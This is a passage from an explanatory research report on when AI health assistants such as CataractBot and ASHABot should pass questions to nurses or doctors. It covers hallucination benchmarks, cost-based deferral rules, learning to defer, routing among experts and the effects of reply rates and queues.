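The firm also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. From these figures we can work out how each model handles 100 questions. The table includes Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* when the ranking was compiled. We calculated Fable 5.1's hallucination rate and Opus 5.5's accuracy from the other published figures.

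| Model, October 2026 | Hallucination rate | Correct | Incorrect | Withheld or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 69% | 68 | 22 | 10 |

Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers and also the most wrong ones. With a fallback, Argon would have sent up to 50 of 100 questions to experts and left two errors undetected, while Fable 5.1 would have sent up to ten and left 22 undetected. Carbon ranks first on the firm's net score, which subtracts one point per error. If each error subtracts nine points instead, Argon overtakes Carbon and the two Claude models fall far below zero.

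Hallucination rates depend heavily on how they are defined. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and changed it to 2% later the same day. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model that month, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies are not measuring the same thing. Part of such a gap can come from the denominator. Carbon's rate, for example, is 11% when measured over the questions it failed to answer correctly, but less than 5% over all questions.

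AA-Omniscience tests what models remember, so it is an imperfect guide to how they behave when given a handbook page. It does show whether a model will decline to answer when told to, which matters for a fallback. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and few false answers may suit systems that pass difficult questions to outside tools. Their example was Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 39% and 81% for GPT-5. The same reasoning applies to passing questions to nurses, as long as there are enough of them.

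### What an unanswered question needs

An assistant needs to recognise why it cannot answer a question, as well as that it cannot, because the reason determines who can help. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute 37.50% of CataractBot's "I don't know" replies to gaps in the knowledge base and 29.38% to questions about a particular patient. Elsewhere they attribute 22.43% to unclear or incomplete questions. These shares should not be added together because they probably have different bases. The first two match 60 and 47 replies out of 160, while the third matches 24 out of 107 or 48 out of 214.

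Questions that the knowledge base doesn't cover should go to a general expert. One patient asked for examples of light yoga postures to do after surgery. Any cataract surgeon could answer that, and the answer would help the next patient who asks.

Some questions about a particular patient, such as "Which lens would be used for my surgery?", can be answered from the hospital's records. A surgeon who doesn't know the patient would have to look up the answer, and software with access to the records could do it faster. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest connecting the chatbot to the hospital's patient management system, but caution that it would then handle identifiable personal data. A lookup won't settle every request. Another patient asked what blood sugar level to maintain before surgery, which may be a decision the treating doctor has yet to make. A patient who writes "I want to postpone my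 surgery" needs a coordinator to change the booking.

Only the person who asked an unclear question can supply the missing information. CataractBot's patients sent fragments such as "For operation", and 1.17% of messages contained more than one question. The bot forwarded unclear questions to experts, who then had to ask for clarification. In 9.38% of their corrections, the experts asked the patient for something, such as to repeat the question or give a patient identification number. Some patients sent what the expert had requested but got another "I don't know" because the bot could not follow the exchange.

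Sachdeva and colleagues propose that a small, cheap language model should spot unclear questions and get the details from the asker before passing them to an expert. A sufficiency check could do part of this if its output showed whether the missing piece was a general fact, a fact about the patient or the meaning of the question. The check would sometimes misclassify questions, and asking for details takes time, which matters to an ASHA in a patient's home.

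The assistant can handle some questions by telling the user where to go for an answer, without asking an expert or looking anything up. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model which declines to answer should tell people where they can find reliable information. CataractBot's experts did this in 4.24% of their corrections, for example by sending patients to the insurance desk, and the software could have done the same without the experts.

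### Questions the software misheard

Speech recognition and translation errors can make an answerable question look unanswerable. In ASHABot's pilot with field staff and researchers, such errors caused most of the "I don't know" replies. The software translated the job title "Asha" as "hope", its meaning in Hindi, so a question about health workers became one about hope. In the field trial, similar errors reached working nurses. The software transcribed "BCG", the tuberculosis vaccine, as "BCC", and one nurse ignored the question because she thought it was about a vaccine she had never heard of. It also turned *vajan* (weight) into *bhajan* (devotional song). The nurses answered that question correctly after listening to the recording, but they were often reluctant to play recordings in public.

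Ramjee and colleagues report that 38.3% of the 264 questions sent to ANMs, or about 101, were voice messages. The ASHAs recorded 470 messages, so at least 21% of spoken questions ended in "I don't know", compared with at most 14% of the others. If spoken questions had ended that way only as often as the others, the ANMs would have received roughly 34 fewer questions and, at 26 prompts per question, nearly 900 fewer prompts. Mishearing probably doesn't account for all of that difference, since the other group includes questions that the software suggested, which were likely to be easier.

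CataractBot answered "I don't know" to about 13% of all questions, compared with 26.74% of spoken questions and 18.64% of questions in Indian languages. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the two higher rates to the language software, but some of those questions would have gone unanswered even in perfect English.

ASHABot's team tried several remedies during the pilot. They had originally given GPT-4 only the English translation of each question. In a comparison, the English alone produced 35 "I don't know" replies, while the Hindi original alone and the two versions together produced 32 each. The gain was small, but the team kept both versions, and the Hindi sometimes helped the model detect a mistake. In a question about a newborn's slow breathing, the transcription software confused *saans* (breathing) with *saas* (mother-in-law). ASHABot pointed out a possible translation error and then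 addressed the breathing. The team also wrote a short dictionary of words that the software often got wrong, such as "Antara", a contraceptive injection that it had transcribed as "Anna".

The remaining fix was to show ASHAs the transcript of their recording alongside each "I don't know", so that they could see what had gone wrong and rephrase. ASHABot still forwarded the question to the nurses. If it had waited for the ASHA to confirm the transcript, the nurses would have received fewer garbled questions, but the ASHA would have faced a delay. Some ASHAs lost confidence in the bot when they saw transcription errors, and a few stopped using voice messages for critical questions. One who normally recorded her questions preferred to ask her ANM which vaccine to give, in case the bot misunderstood her and she gave the wrong one.

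## Deciding when a question is worth an expert's time

Detection methods estimate the risk that the assistant will answer a question wrongly. Whether that risk justifies a nurse's time depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, how much better the nurse's answer is likely to be, and how long the asker would have to wait for it.

### From rejecting to deferring

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the simplest version of this decision for pattern-recognition systems that can either classify an item or reject it, giving no answer. Suppose the penalty is zero for a correct answer, L for a wrong one and R for a rejection. If the chance of error is e, the average penalty for answering is e × L, so the system should reject whenever e is greater than R/L. If R is a fifth of L, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. It does not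 need an exact probability, because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

Chow's R is the same for every item. In a human fallback, the cost of not answering depends on the person who takes over, who can also be wrong, spends time on the question and keeps the asker waiting. Let h be the expert's chance of error, C the cost of the consultation and D the cost of the delay. Deferring then costs h × L + C + D on average, which is less than the cost of answering when

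e > h + (C + D) / L

An expert who is no more accurate than the assistant is never worth asking, even when the assistant's answer is doubtful. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives nearly the same threshold for AI agents that can pass a task to a more capable agent. It adds a term for the work the first agent would still have to do if it kept the task, so passing the task on is more attractive early than late.

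### A worked example

Suppose a wrong answer costs 100, a consultation 5 and the delay 3, and experts are wrong 4% of the time. Consulting an expert is then worthwhile when the assistant's risk of error exceeds 4% + (5 + 3)/100, or 12%. Suppose also that of 1,000 questions, 800 are routine and carry a 2% risk of error, 150 carry 15% and 50 carry 40%. These figures are invented, and only their ratios matter.

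| Policy | Questions sent to experts | Expected wrong answers | Cost of wrong answers | Cost of consulting and waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 58.5 | 5,850 | 0 | 5,850 |
| Defer the riskiest 200 | 200 | 24 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Defer only the riskiest 50 | 50 | 40.5 | 4,050 | 400 | 4,450 |
| Defer everything | 1,000 | 40 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |

Sending every question to the experts costs three times as much as following the rule and produces more wrong answers (40 instead of 24), because the experts make twice as many mistakes as the assistant on the 800 routine questions.

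CataractBot resembles the last row, except that its doctors mostly just approve drafts that patients already have, so consulting and waiting both cost much less. If together they cost 1 instead of 8, the threshold would fall to 5%. Even then, checking the routine questions would be worthwhile only if the doctors were wrong less than 1% of the time.

Nobody can say exactly what a wrong answer about iron syrup costs, but a rough estimate may be enough. In the example, the rule picks the same 200 questions for any error cost above about 73. At an error cost of 50, the threshold rises to 20% and only the 50 riskiest questions go to an expert.

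A single threshold for all questions is harder to defend. If a wrong answer about a dosage costs 1,000, the threshold is 4.8%. If a wrong answer about yoga costs 10, the threshold is 84%, so almost no yoga question is worth a consultation. Urgency raises the threshold, because a correct answer that arrives too late is worth little. If the delay costs 30 instead of 3, the threshold rises from 12% to 39%. When a question is both urgent and dangerous, an automatic answer is too risky and a relay to an expert is too slow, so the assistant does better to tell the asker whom to call.

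### When expert time is limited

The third row of the table shows what happens if the experts can take only 50 questions. Consulting an expert saves 28 on each question with a 40% risk (40 minus 12) and 3 on each with a 15% risk, so the 50 places should go to the first group. The next 150 consultations would save 3 each, so it is worth paying up to 3 above the usual 5 for the extra expert time each one needs. Any consultations beyond those would lose 10 each.

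When experts can take only a limited number of questions, they should get the ones where their help brings the largest net benefit, which may not be the ones the assistant is most likely to get wrong. If the assistant has a 40% risk of error on a question and experts are wrong 35% of the time, sending it lowers the risk by only 5 percentage points, which may not justify the expert's time. Sending a question with a 15% risk that experts nearly always get right lowers the risk by almost 15 points. If some questions take much longer than others, it is fairer to compare the benefit per minute of the expert's time.

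A clinic cannot rank a day's questions before they arrive, so it has to choose a cut-off from past traffic. With capacity for 5% of questions, it sets the cut-off at the level of risk that 5% of past questions exceeded, and adjusts it when the mix of questions changes or a queue builds up. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier method that minimises the total penalty for errors while capping the share of rejected cases. In the paper's own method, the user sets separate caps for positive and negative cases and doesn't need to specify penalties. This suits a service that knows how many cases its staff can review but cannot assign a penalty to a missed diagnosis.

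### When experts do not reply

So far, the example assumes that every expert replies. In ASHABot's trial, only 7.2% of the questions sent to nurses led to a consensus answer. Suppose that a question left unanswered costs 20, and that the consultation and the delay cost 8 whether or not a reply comes. Deferring then costs

8 + 0.072 × 4 + 0.928 × 20 ≈ 26.8

and the threshold rises from 12% to about 27%. Only the 50 riskiest questions still qualify, for a total cost of about 5,190. A clinic that kept its 12% threshold and sent 200 questions would pay about 6,970, which is more than if it had never consulted anyone.

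At that reply rate, the relay is also worse than a plain "I don't know". If an unanswered question counts as a loss of 20, declining at once gives a loss of 20 and lets the asker go straight to a supervisor, while deferring gives a loss of 26.8. The assistant should then answer when its risk is below 20% and otherwise decline without forwarding the question to the nurses. With these figures, a relay gives a smaller loss than declining only if more than half of the questions get an answer.

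With a quorum of one, ASHABot would probably have exceeded that threshold, at 63% or more. The relay would then have been better than a plain "I don't know" only if a single nurse was wrong less than about 7% of the time.

### Learning to defer

The cost rule treats the expert's error rate as a known number. In practice it varies from question to question, and researchers have tried to learn it from past cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this learning to defer. Each training example includes the correct answer and the expert's own answer. Let s be 1 if the system defers the example and 0 if it does not. Training then minimises the sum, over all examples, of

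(1 − s) × model's loss + s × expert's loss

where "loss" is a measure of how wrong an answer is. If the expert's loss is the same on every example, this reduces to Chow's problem. Madras and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and does badly on the kind that lacks pigment. Chow's rule would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should keep them despite its doubts.

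In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) assign a loss of 1 when the final answer is wrong, whether it comes from the model or the expert, and 0 otherwise. They prove that the best policy defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If the loss also includes a charge for each consultation, this policy becomes the cost rule above.

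It is hard to train a model to minimise a count of mistakes directly. Training makes small changes to the model's internal numbers in whichever direction reduces the loss, but a small change usually leaves the count the same, so there is no direction to follow. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute. Even perfect training on a poor substitute can lead to the wrong deferrals, because its minimum may be in the wrong place. A substitute is called consistent if minimising it also minimises the true loss, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule.

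Mozannar and Sontag obtain a consistent substitute by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. The model gives each answer, including "defer", a score, and the scores add up to 1. The loss on an example is

−log(score of the correct answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(score of "defer")

Suppose the model's best answer to a question has a 70% chance of being right and the expert has a 90% chance. After ideal training, the scores are 0.70/1.90 ≈ 0.37 for the answer and 0.90/1.90 ≈ 0.47 for "defer", so the system defers. The scores rank the two options correctly, but 0.37 is far below the answer's actual 70% chance of being right, so it can't be read as that probability.

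Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together, which helps most when the model is too simple to handle every case. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A linear classifier trained alone fits neither group because it tries to fit both. Trained with the deferral rule, it can fit just the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. The consistency guarantee is weaker for such simple models, though. According to Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), later work showed that training with Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 loss can miss a perfect solution available to the model, and developed replacement losses that avoid this.

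Two-stage training leaves the model unchanged and trains only the deferral rule. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, argue that this suits language models, which are often too expensive to retrain alongside a deferral rule. A clinic that rents its model has no other choice. The clinic still needs past questions with both the expert's reply and the correct answer. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that most research assumes such replies are available or easy to get. A service that gets as few replies as ASHABot did would take a long time to collect a training set.

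In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a two-stage rule for content moderation, in which a language model labels posts and people review some of the labels. A small statistical model predicts whether each label is right from the language model's word probabilities, its stated confidence and its reports of unclear evidence or policy. With GPT-4o-mini on a set of English texts, they report a cost of $38, compared with $132 for the best simple confidence cut-off and $127 for no review at all. Their rule sent 148 texts to reviewers, while the simple cut-off sent 331.

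The $38 cannot be the full cost, because the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. Without review, the 150 errors in the test set cost $127, or about 85 cents each, and a review costs about 0.64 times as much, or 54 cents. The published formula subtracts the value of each error that reviewers catch, even though the count of missed errors already excludes it. If each cost is counted once, the trained rule costs roughly $120 and the simple cut-off roughly $220. Training greatly improved on the simple cut-off but was barely better than no review. At these prices, a review saves money only when the label has more than a 64% chance of being wrong, and few labels do.

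### Leaving the decision to the model

A developer could skip the training and tell the language model what an expert costs. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models then make sensible choices. The study gave seven open models 2,291 multiple-choice questions and the option of consulting an expert. A correct answer earned one point whether the model or the expert gave it, and each consultation deducted points. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy and the deductions, in 54 combinations.

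With the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer left the model with −0.5 points or less, while a wrong answer of its own would have scored 0. The models still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. Their consultation rates also changed little with the expert's stated accuracy. When help carried no penalty and stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, consultation rates should have risen by 42 to 72 percentage points under the cost rule. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 percentage points to a rise of 5.6.

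These were fairly small models with reasoning mode switched off. You et al. ran a shorter test on 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. At the highest charge, where a model should never consult, 28 of them consulted clearly more than 5% of the time.

The seven models could tell which of two numbers was larger at least 98.5% of the time, but they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time when they had to work it out from the accuracies and charges. When they were given the two expected scores, they chose correctly 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. In a follow-up with three of the models, however, adding such scores to the prompt made their answers to the questions less accurate.

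Taking the decision away from the model worked better. In another test, eight models could answer trivia questions themselves or ask a larger model that was right 64% of the time. You et al. kept all the answers fixed and used a few lines of ordinary code to apply the cost rule. This earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices. The code did just as well with a single average accuracy for each model as with a confidence figure for each question, so the gain came from applying the costs correctly.

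Fine-tuning (further training on examples) also helped, cutting the points lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%, but the models became less consistent across situations where consulting was worth exactly the same.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, found similar problems in tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. They told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or pass it to a person. GPT-5-mini switched to acting at an accuracy of about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano only at 91%. If an error costs four times as much as asking a person, the right switching point is 75%. Stating that ratio in the prompt raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct decisions only from 62.0% to 63.9%, but adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%. After fine-tuning on worked calculations, the model was right practically every time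 when the prompt stated the accuracy, and about 84% of the time when it didn't and the model made up a figure.

### When the confidence estimates are wrong

The cost rule depends on the estimate of e. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in this estimate, in either direction, raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. The model was overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition they tested.

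Overstating risk can cost more than understating it by the same amount. In the worked example, an assistant that understates its risk by 11 percentage points treats the 15% questions as 4% questions and answers them itself. It sends only the 50 riskiest questions to experts, for a total cost of 4,450 instead of 4,000. An assistant that overstates its risk by 11 points treats the routine questions as 13% risks and sends all 1,000 questions to experts, for a total cost of 12,000. There are so many routine questions that sending them all costs far more than missing some of the hard ones. The balance would change if errors cost much more, or if the understated risks were in the 40% group.

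Once a clinic has measured a constant bias, it can correct for it by moving the threshold, but it can do much less with a score that does not separate right answers from wrong ones. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, simulated streams of 100,000 questions with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and a small additional penalty for waiting. The confidence score was the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. It was a reasonable guide to accuracy on school mathematics problems but nearly useless on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. There, accuracy hardly changed with the score until all 20 answers agreed, and even then it was only 79% for one small model and 68% for a smaller one. Ignoring the waiting penalty, a review is worthwhile whenever accuracy is below 75%, so even the smaller model's unanimous answers needed checking.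 A policy that took the score at face value would have treated those answers as certain. On MedMCQA, such a policy incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable penalty as the best policy that learned from expert replies.

A system that learns from expert replies finds out whether its deferred answers were right, but nobody checks the answers it sends out by itself. If a few early results make a score look more reliable than it is, the system stops deferring questions with that score and never receives the evidence that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy for each score until enough replies have come in. Their simulation assumes that the experts are always right and always reply eventually, which ASHABot's nurses did not.

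A service can also set different thresholds for different kinds of question. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold does not give the best balance between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A health assistant could have one threshold for dosage questions and another for diet questions, each set using questions of that kind that experts have already judged. Rare kinds of question may never have enough judged examples to set a threshold this way.

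## Choosing whom to ask and getting a reply in time

The cost rule assumes a single expert with a known error rate, but real services have several people to choose from, who differ in what they know, how busy they are and whether they answer messages. A service can send a question to a named person responsible for the asker, to whoever is most likely to answer it well, or to a pool of people at once.

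### One person, the best match or a pool

CataractBot sends each medical question to the surgeon who will operate on the patient. The surgeon knows the case and can decide what the patient should do, which matters even for questions that sound general. When one patient asked about oily food after surgery, the bot advised keeping to the usual diet. A doctor changed the answer to say that the patient should avoid oily food, because it can cause a cough that strains the eyes. Sachdeva and colleagues found that such corrections often reflected a doctor's own preferences, so another surgeon might have approved the first answer. Patients need consistent instructions, and the operating surgeon is the obvious person to give them.

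The drawback is that the answer depends on one person's availability. CataractBot therefore brings in an escalation doctor after three hours, and from then on either doctor can settle the question. But a shared backup can easily become another bottleneck. In the large study, four surgeons shared one escalation doctor, who also reviewed new entries for the knowledge base. About 656 of the 1,268 medical questions passed the three-hour limit, so that doctor received roughly twice as many questions as the average surgeon (317).

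ASHABot asks a pool of nurses, so no particular nurse has to be free, and several replies give some protection against one nurse's mistake. However, many people read each question. In the trial, nurses opened each unanswered question 5.6 times on average, after 26 prompts. When a clinic applies the cost rule to a pool, the cost of the consultation has to include everyone who reads the question, whether or not they contribute to the answer.

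Matching falls between the two. The software sends each question to one person, as CataractBot does, but chooses that person to suit the question. CataractBot does this crudely by splitting questions between doctors and coordinators, and Jain lists using different experts for different types of question as a standard step in the chatbots his group builds. A finer version might learn that one nurse is strong on vaccines and another on newborn care.

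The choice between a named clinician, matching and a pool should depend on why the assistant could not answer. A question that needs a decision about one patient's treatment should go to the named clinician, even if the reply is slow. If the knowledge base lacks a general fact, matching or a pool will usually be faster.

### Learning who should get which question

Researchers call the general problem multiple-expert deferral. Every possible answerer j has a cost for a question x:

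cost of j on x = L × (chance that j gets x wrong) + cost of asking j

where L is the cost of a wrong answer. The question should go to whoever has the lowest cost, and the assistant competes as one of the answerers. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 100, asking a nurse costs 5, asking a doctor costs 12 and using the assistant costs nothing.

| Question | Assistant | Nurse | Doctor | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
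| Routine vaccine date | 2% wrong, cost 2 | 4% wrong, cost 9 | 2% wrong, cost 14 | Assistant |
| Feeding a small newborn | 15% wrong, cost 15 | 4% wrong, cost 9 | 2% wrong, cost 14 | Nurse |
| Two drugs in pregnancy | 40% wrong, cost 40 | 30% wrong, cost 35 | 5% wrong, cost 17 | Doctor |

With only a confidence cut-off, the software would have sent the last two questions to a person, but it would have had no way to choose which person. Asking the nurse about the two drugs would have been nearly as bad as letting the assistant answer.

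Mao and colleagues extend both ways of training a deferral rule, or router, to several experts. Developers can train the router together with the assistant, adding each expert to the assistant's possible answers, or train it separately, treating the finished assistant as another expert.

Either way, the standard method needs every expert's reply to every training question. With 15 nurses and 1,000 questions, that makes 15,000 replies, about 19 times as many messages as the ANMs sent in ASHABot's whole trial. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* presents a method that needs fewer replies. For each training question, it picks one expert at random and compares the routing rules that are still plausible given the replies so far. The more the rules disagree about that expert, the more likely the method is to ask. If they all agree, it probably doesn't ask. In training, replies it was unlikely to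 collect count for more, which corrects for the ones it skipped.

The method asks at most one expert per training question. In experiments on several classification datasets, it matched the accuracy of the standard method with less than 40% of the expert queries, and the reduction grew with the number of experts. In the most favourable case the theory covers, quadrupling the training questions only about doubles the queries needed, ignoring slow-growing terms. However, the trainers must already know the right answer to each training question, and the experts must reply when asked. ASHABot's team could have had doctors write reference answers, but had no way to guarantee that experts would reply.

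A router trained once also goes out of date, because people change shifts, leave, get tired or learn. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that keeps learning while in use. For each question, it receives a list of the available experts and chooses one of them or one of its own answers. The only feedback is whether that choice was right, so the router must occasionally choose at random to detect when an expert it rarely picks has improved.

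Dang and colleagues prove that, under certain technical assumptions, the total extra loss from this learning over T questions, compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight, grows no faster than T to the power of 2/3. With 1,000 times as many questions, the limit on the total is 100 times as high, so the limit per question falls to a tenth. This kind of learning therefore suits a service with a lot of traffic and quick feedback. But ASHABot received only 264 difficult questions in three and a half months, and nobody routinely established whether each nurse's reply was correct.

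Experts who give wrong answers can also be worth asking if their errors are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Suppose its forecasts are 3 degrees too high, with additional random errors of about 1 degree. Its average squared error is 3² + 1² = 10. If the consultation cost is 2, the total for asking is 12, which is worse than the assistant's own squared error of, say, 4. If the software subtracts the 3 degrees first, the total falls to 1 + 2 = 3, and asking is better.

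Their method settles how it will correct an expert before it buys the answer. If M is the expert's answer and h the assistant's own prediction, the final prediction is

M + Δ(M − h)

where Δ is a correction that depends on how far the two disagree. The software learns one correction for each expert and another from all of them together, which helps with newcomers. A correction learned from few examples is poor and makes a good expert look bad, so the router might stop asking too early. Montreuil and colleagues calculate how large this effect can be and have the router allow for it. On four test streams, the method had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

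This works for numbers whose true value soon becomes known in every case. A hospital could use it to adjust a coordinator's estimates of how long operations take. It would be a bad way to handle a dosage from a nurse, because the patient would receive a dose that nobody had specified.

These methods mainly learn who answers correctly, but ASHABot's first problem was finding people who would reply. A router that learned both accuracy and responsiveness from the trial's records would send nearly everything to the one ANM who wrote 244 of the 788 messages. Any matching system therefore needs a cap on each person's questions, or a penalty for asking someone that rises with each question they have already received.

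### How many people to ask

A pool with a quorum needs enough people to make several replies likely. Suppose that n people each reply with probability p, independently of one another. The chance of at least three replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ − ½·n(n − 1)·p²·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²

where the three terms after the 1 are the chances of no reply, one reply and two replies. Ramjee and colleagues report 2.28 replies per question from 15 ANMs, which gives p = 2.28/15 = 0.152. The chance of reaching three is then 1 − 0.084 − 0.227 − 0.284, or about 40%. With 30 people it is about 86%. Keeping the 15 nurses but lowering the quorum to two would raise it from 40% to 69%.

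ASHABot reached a consensus on only 7% of its deferred questions, far below 40%. Based on a simple model, this suggests that missing replies alone do not explain its failures. The nurses were not equally likely to reply, and they probably all avoided the same unclear questions, but neither fact changes the result much. If one nurse replies to 70% of questions, three never reply and the other eleven share the remaining replies, the chance is still about 40%. If replies cluster on some questions as much as the trial's standard deviation implies, it is about 39%.

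The reply counts also suggest that some of the 245 questions without a consensus answer failed for reasons other than a lack of replies. If all of them had lacked replies, they would have received at most two each, or 490 in total. An average of 2.28 over 264 questions makes about 602 replies, so the 19 successful questions would have needed about six each. This is possible but unlikely, unless the average left out the questions that nobody answered.

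Some questions probably failed even after getting three replies, because the replies were irrelevant, contradictory or just "I don't know". The model matches the observed 7% if about 43% of the replies were usable. The last column of the table applies this rate to a larger pool.

| People asked | At least one reply | At least three replies | At least three usable replies, if 43% are usable |
|---|---|---|---|
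| 10 | 81% | 19% | 2% |
| 15 | 92% | 40% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 60% | 14% |
| 30 | 99% | 86% | 32% |

Doubling the pool to 30 nurses would help a great deal if the only problem were that nurses don't reply. But if many replies are also unusable, two-thirds of the questions would still fail, and clearer questions might help more than adding nurses.

### Asking in waves

ASHABot's later schedule, which Jain describes, asks up to 30 ANMs. The software sends the question to ten immediately, to ten more after one hour and to another ten after two. It stops once it has three relevant replies, or after four hours.

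Sending questions in waves takes up less of the nurses' attention. If everyone who was going to reply did so within the hour, the first ten nurses asked would be enough for 19% of questions and the first twenty for 60%. The software would then ask about 22 nurses per question on average instead of 30. Slower replies reduce this benefit, because the next wave goes out before the earlier nurses have answered.

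The deadline makes the quorum harder to reach. The first ten nurses have four hours to reply, the second ten have three and the last ten have two. If half of the replies that would eventually arrive came too late, the chance of getting three replies from 30 people would fall from 86% to about 40%, the same as with 15 people and no deadline.

The time of day may matter even more. In the trial, the ANMs' replies peaked at 1 p.m. and stopped at 5 p.m. If they still keep those hours, the first wave would have two hours to reply to a question asked at 3 p.m., the second would have one, and the third would be asked when nobody is replying. A question asked at 8 p.m. would expire at midnight, and one asked at 8 a.m. would expire an hour before the 1 p.m. peak. A clock that counted only the hours in which nurses usually reply would avoid these problems, but an ASHA with an evening question would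 wait until the next day.

ASHAs sent 37% of their messages between 5 and 9 a.m., partly to prepare for the day's visits. A question sent at 6 a.m. reaches nurses when many of them are looking at their phones. For these early questions, asking all 30 nurses at the start might be better than holding 20 back until the clinics open.

### Why waiting grows so fast

The quorum model ignores the possibility that questions pile up. Queueing theory studies this, and its simplest model has one person who answers questions in order of arrival. Questions arrive at random, a per hour on average, and the person can answer c per hour, with some taking longer than others. The average time from a question's arrival to its answer is

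1 / (c − a) hours

An expert who can answer six questions an hour needs ten minutes for each. When four questions arrive per hour, each takes 30 minutes on average from arrival to answer, including the ten minutes of work. The average rises to an hour at five arrivals per hour and doubles to two hours at 5.5.

The average hides a second effect. Each new question also delays those behind it, by a / (c − a)² hours in total.

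| Questions per hour | Share of time the expert is busy | Average time per question | Extra waiting that one more question causes for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours | 22 hours |

When questions arrive at 5.5 an hour, a person who sends one more waits two hours and adds a total of 22 hours to everyone else's waits. A clinic that counts only the asker's own delay in the cost rule will badly underestimate the delay that deferring causes when its experts are busy.

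Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, turn this into a rule. Their case is a social media platform where software decides whether to keep each post and may also send it to a human reviewer. The software knows only the type of post, so its decision will be wrong for some posts of that type. An unreviewed mistake does harm for as long as people are still looking at the post, which they call its lifetime. Their rule sends a post to a reviewer only if

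w × expected harm per period × lifetime ≥ number of similar posts already waiting

where w is a fixed weight. The left side is the harm that a review could prevent, and the right side stands for the delay that the post would impose on others. When nothing is waiting, almost any post qualifies. As the queue grows, a post must carry more risk to get in.

One of the paper's simulations has two types of post with a lifetime of up to 500 periods. On the first type, the software is wrong about 16% of the time and the expected harm per period is about 0.08. On the second, borderline type, it is wrong about 46% of the time and the expected harm is about 0.35. If w is 1 divided by the square root of 2 × 500, the formula used elsewhere in the paper, posts of the first type go to a reviewer only while no more than one is waiting, and posts of the second type only while no more than five are. A fixed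 threshold would send the same posts regardless of queue length.

In that simulation, posts arrived faster than the reviewers could handle them, and the staff fell from nine reviewers to two for the last 1,000 of every 5,000 periods. Lykouris and Weng compared their queue-based rule with five that ignored the queue, though one of the five adjusted to current arrivals and staffing. The extra loss under their rule stayed close to zero for every lifetime tested, while under the others it generally rose in proportion to the lifetime.

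In a second simulation, a version of the rule that chose posts by the queue alone never sent one type to a reviewer, because posts of the other type were so numerous and long-lived. The software therefore never learned that 95% of the unreviewed type were harmful, and it kept misjudging them. Lykouris and Weng solved this by reserving one priority place for a post from any type whose correct treatment is still uncertain. A health service could do the same for a rare topic that everyday questions would otherwise crowd out.

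Their model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that the platform knows each post's lifetime. A clinic would have to estimate its reviewers' error rates and each question's lifetime. Even a rough estimate of the lifetime is useful, because an answer about a patient waiting in the room is worth much less by evening. Expired questions should leave the queue so that they don't delay others.

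In its trial, ASHABot sent the nurses every question it answered with "I don't know", regardless of how many were already waiting. A queue-sensitive version would forward all such questions when the queue was short and only the riskier ones when it was long. It would tell the other askers straight away to consult the handbook or call a supervisor, so that they did not wait for an answer that was unlikely to come.

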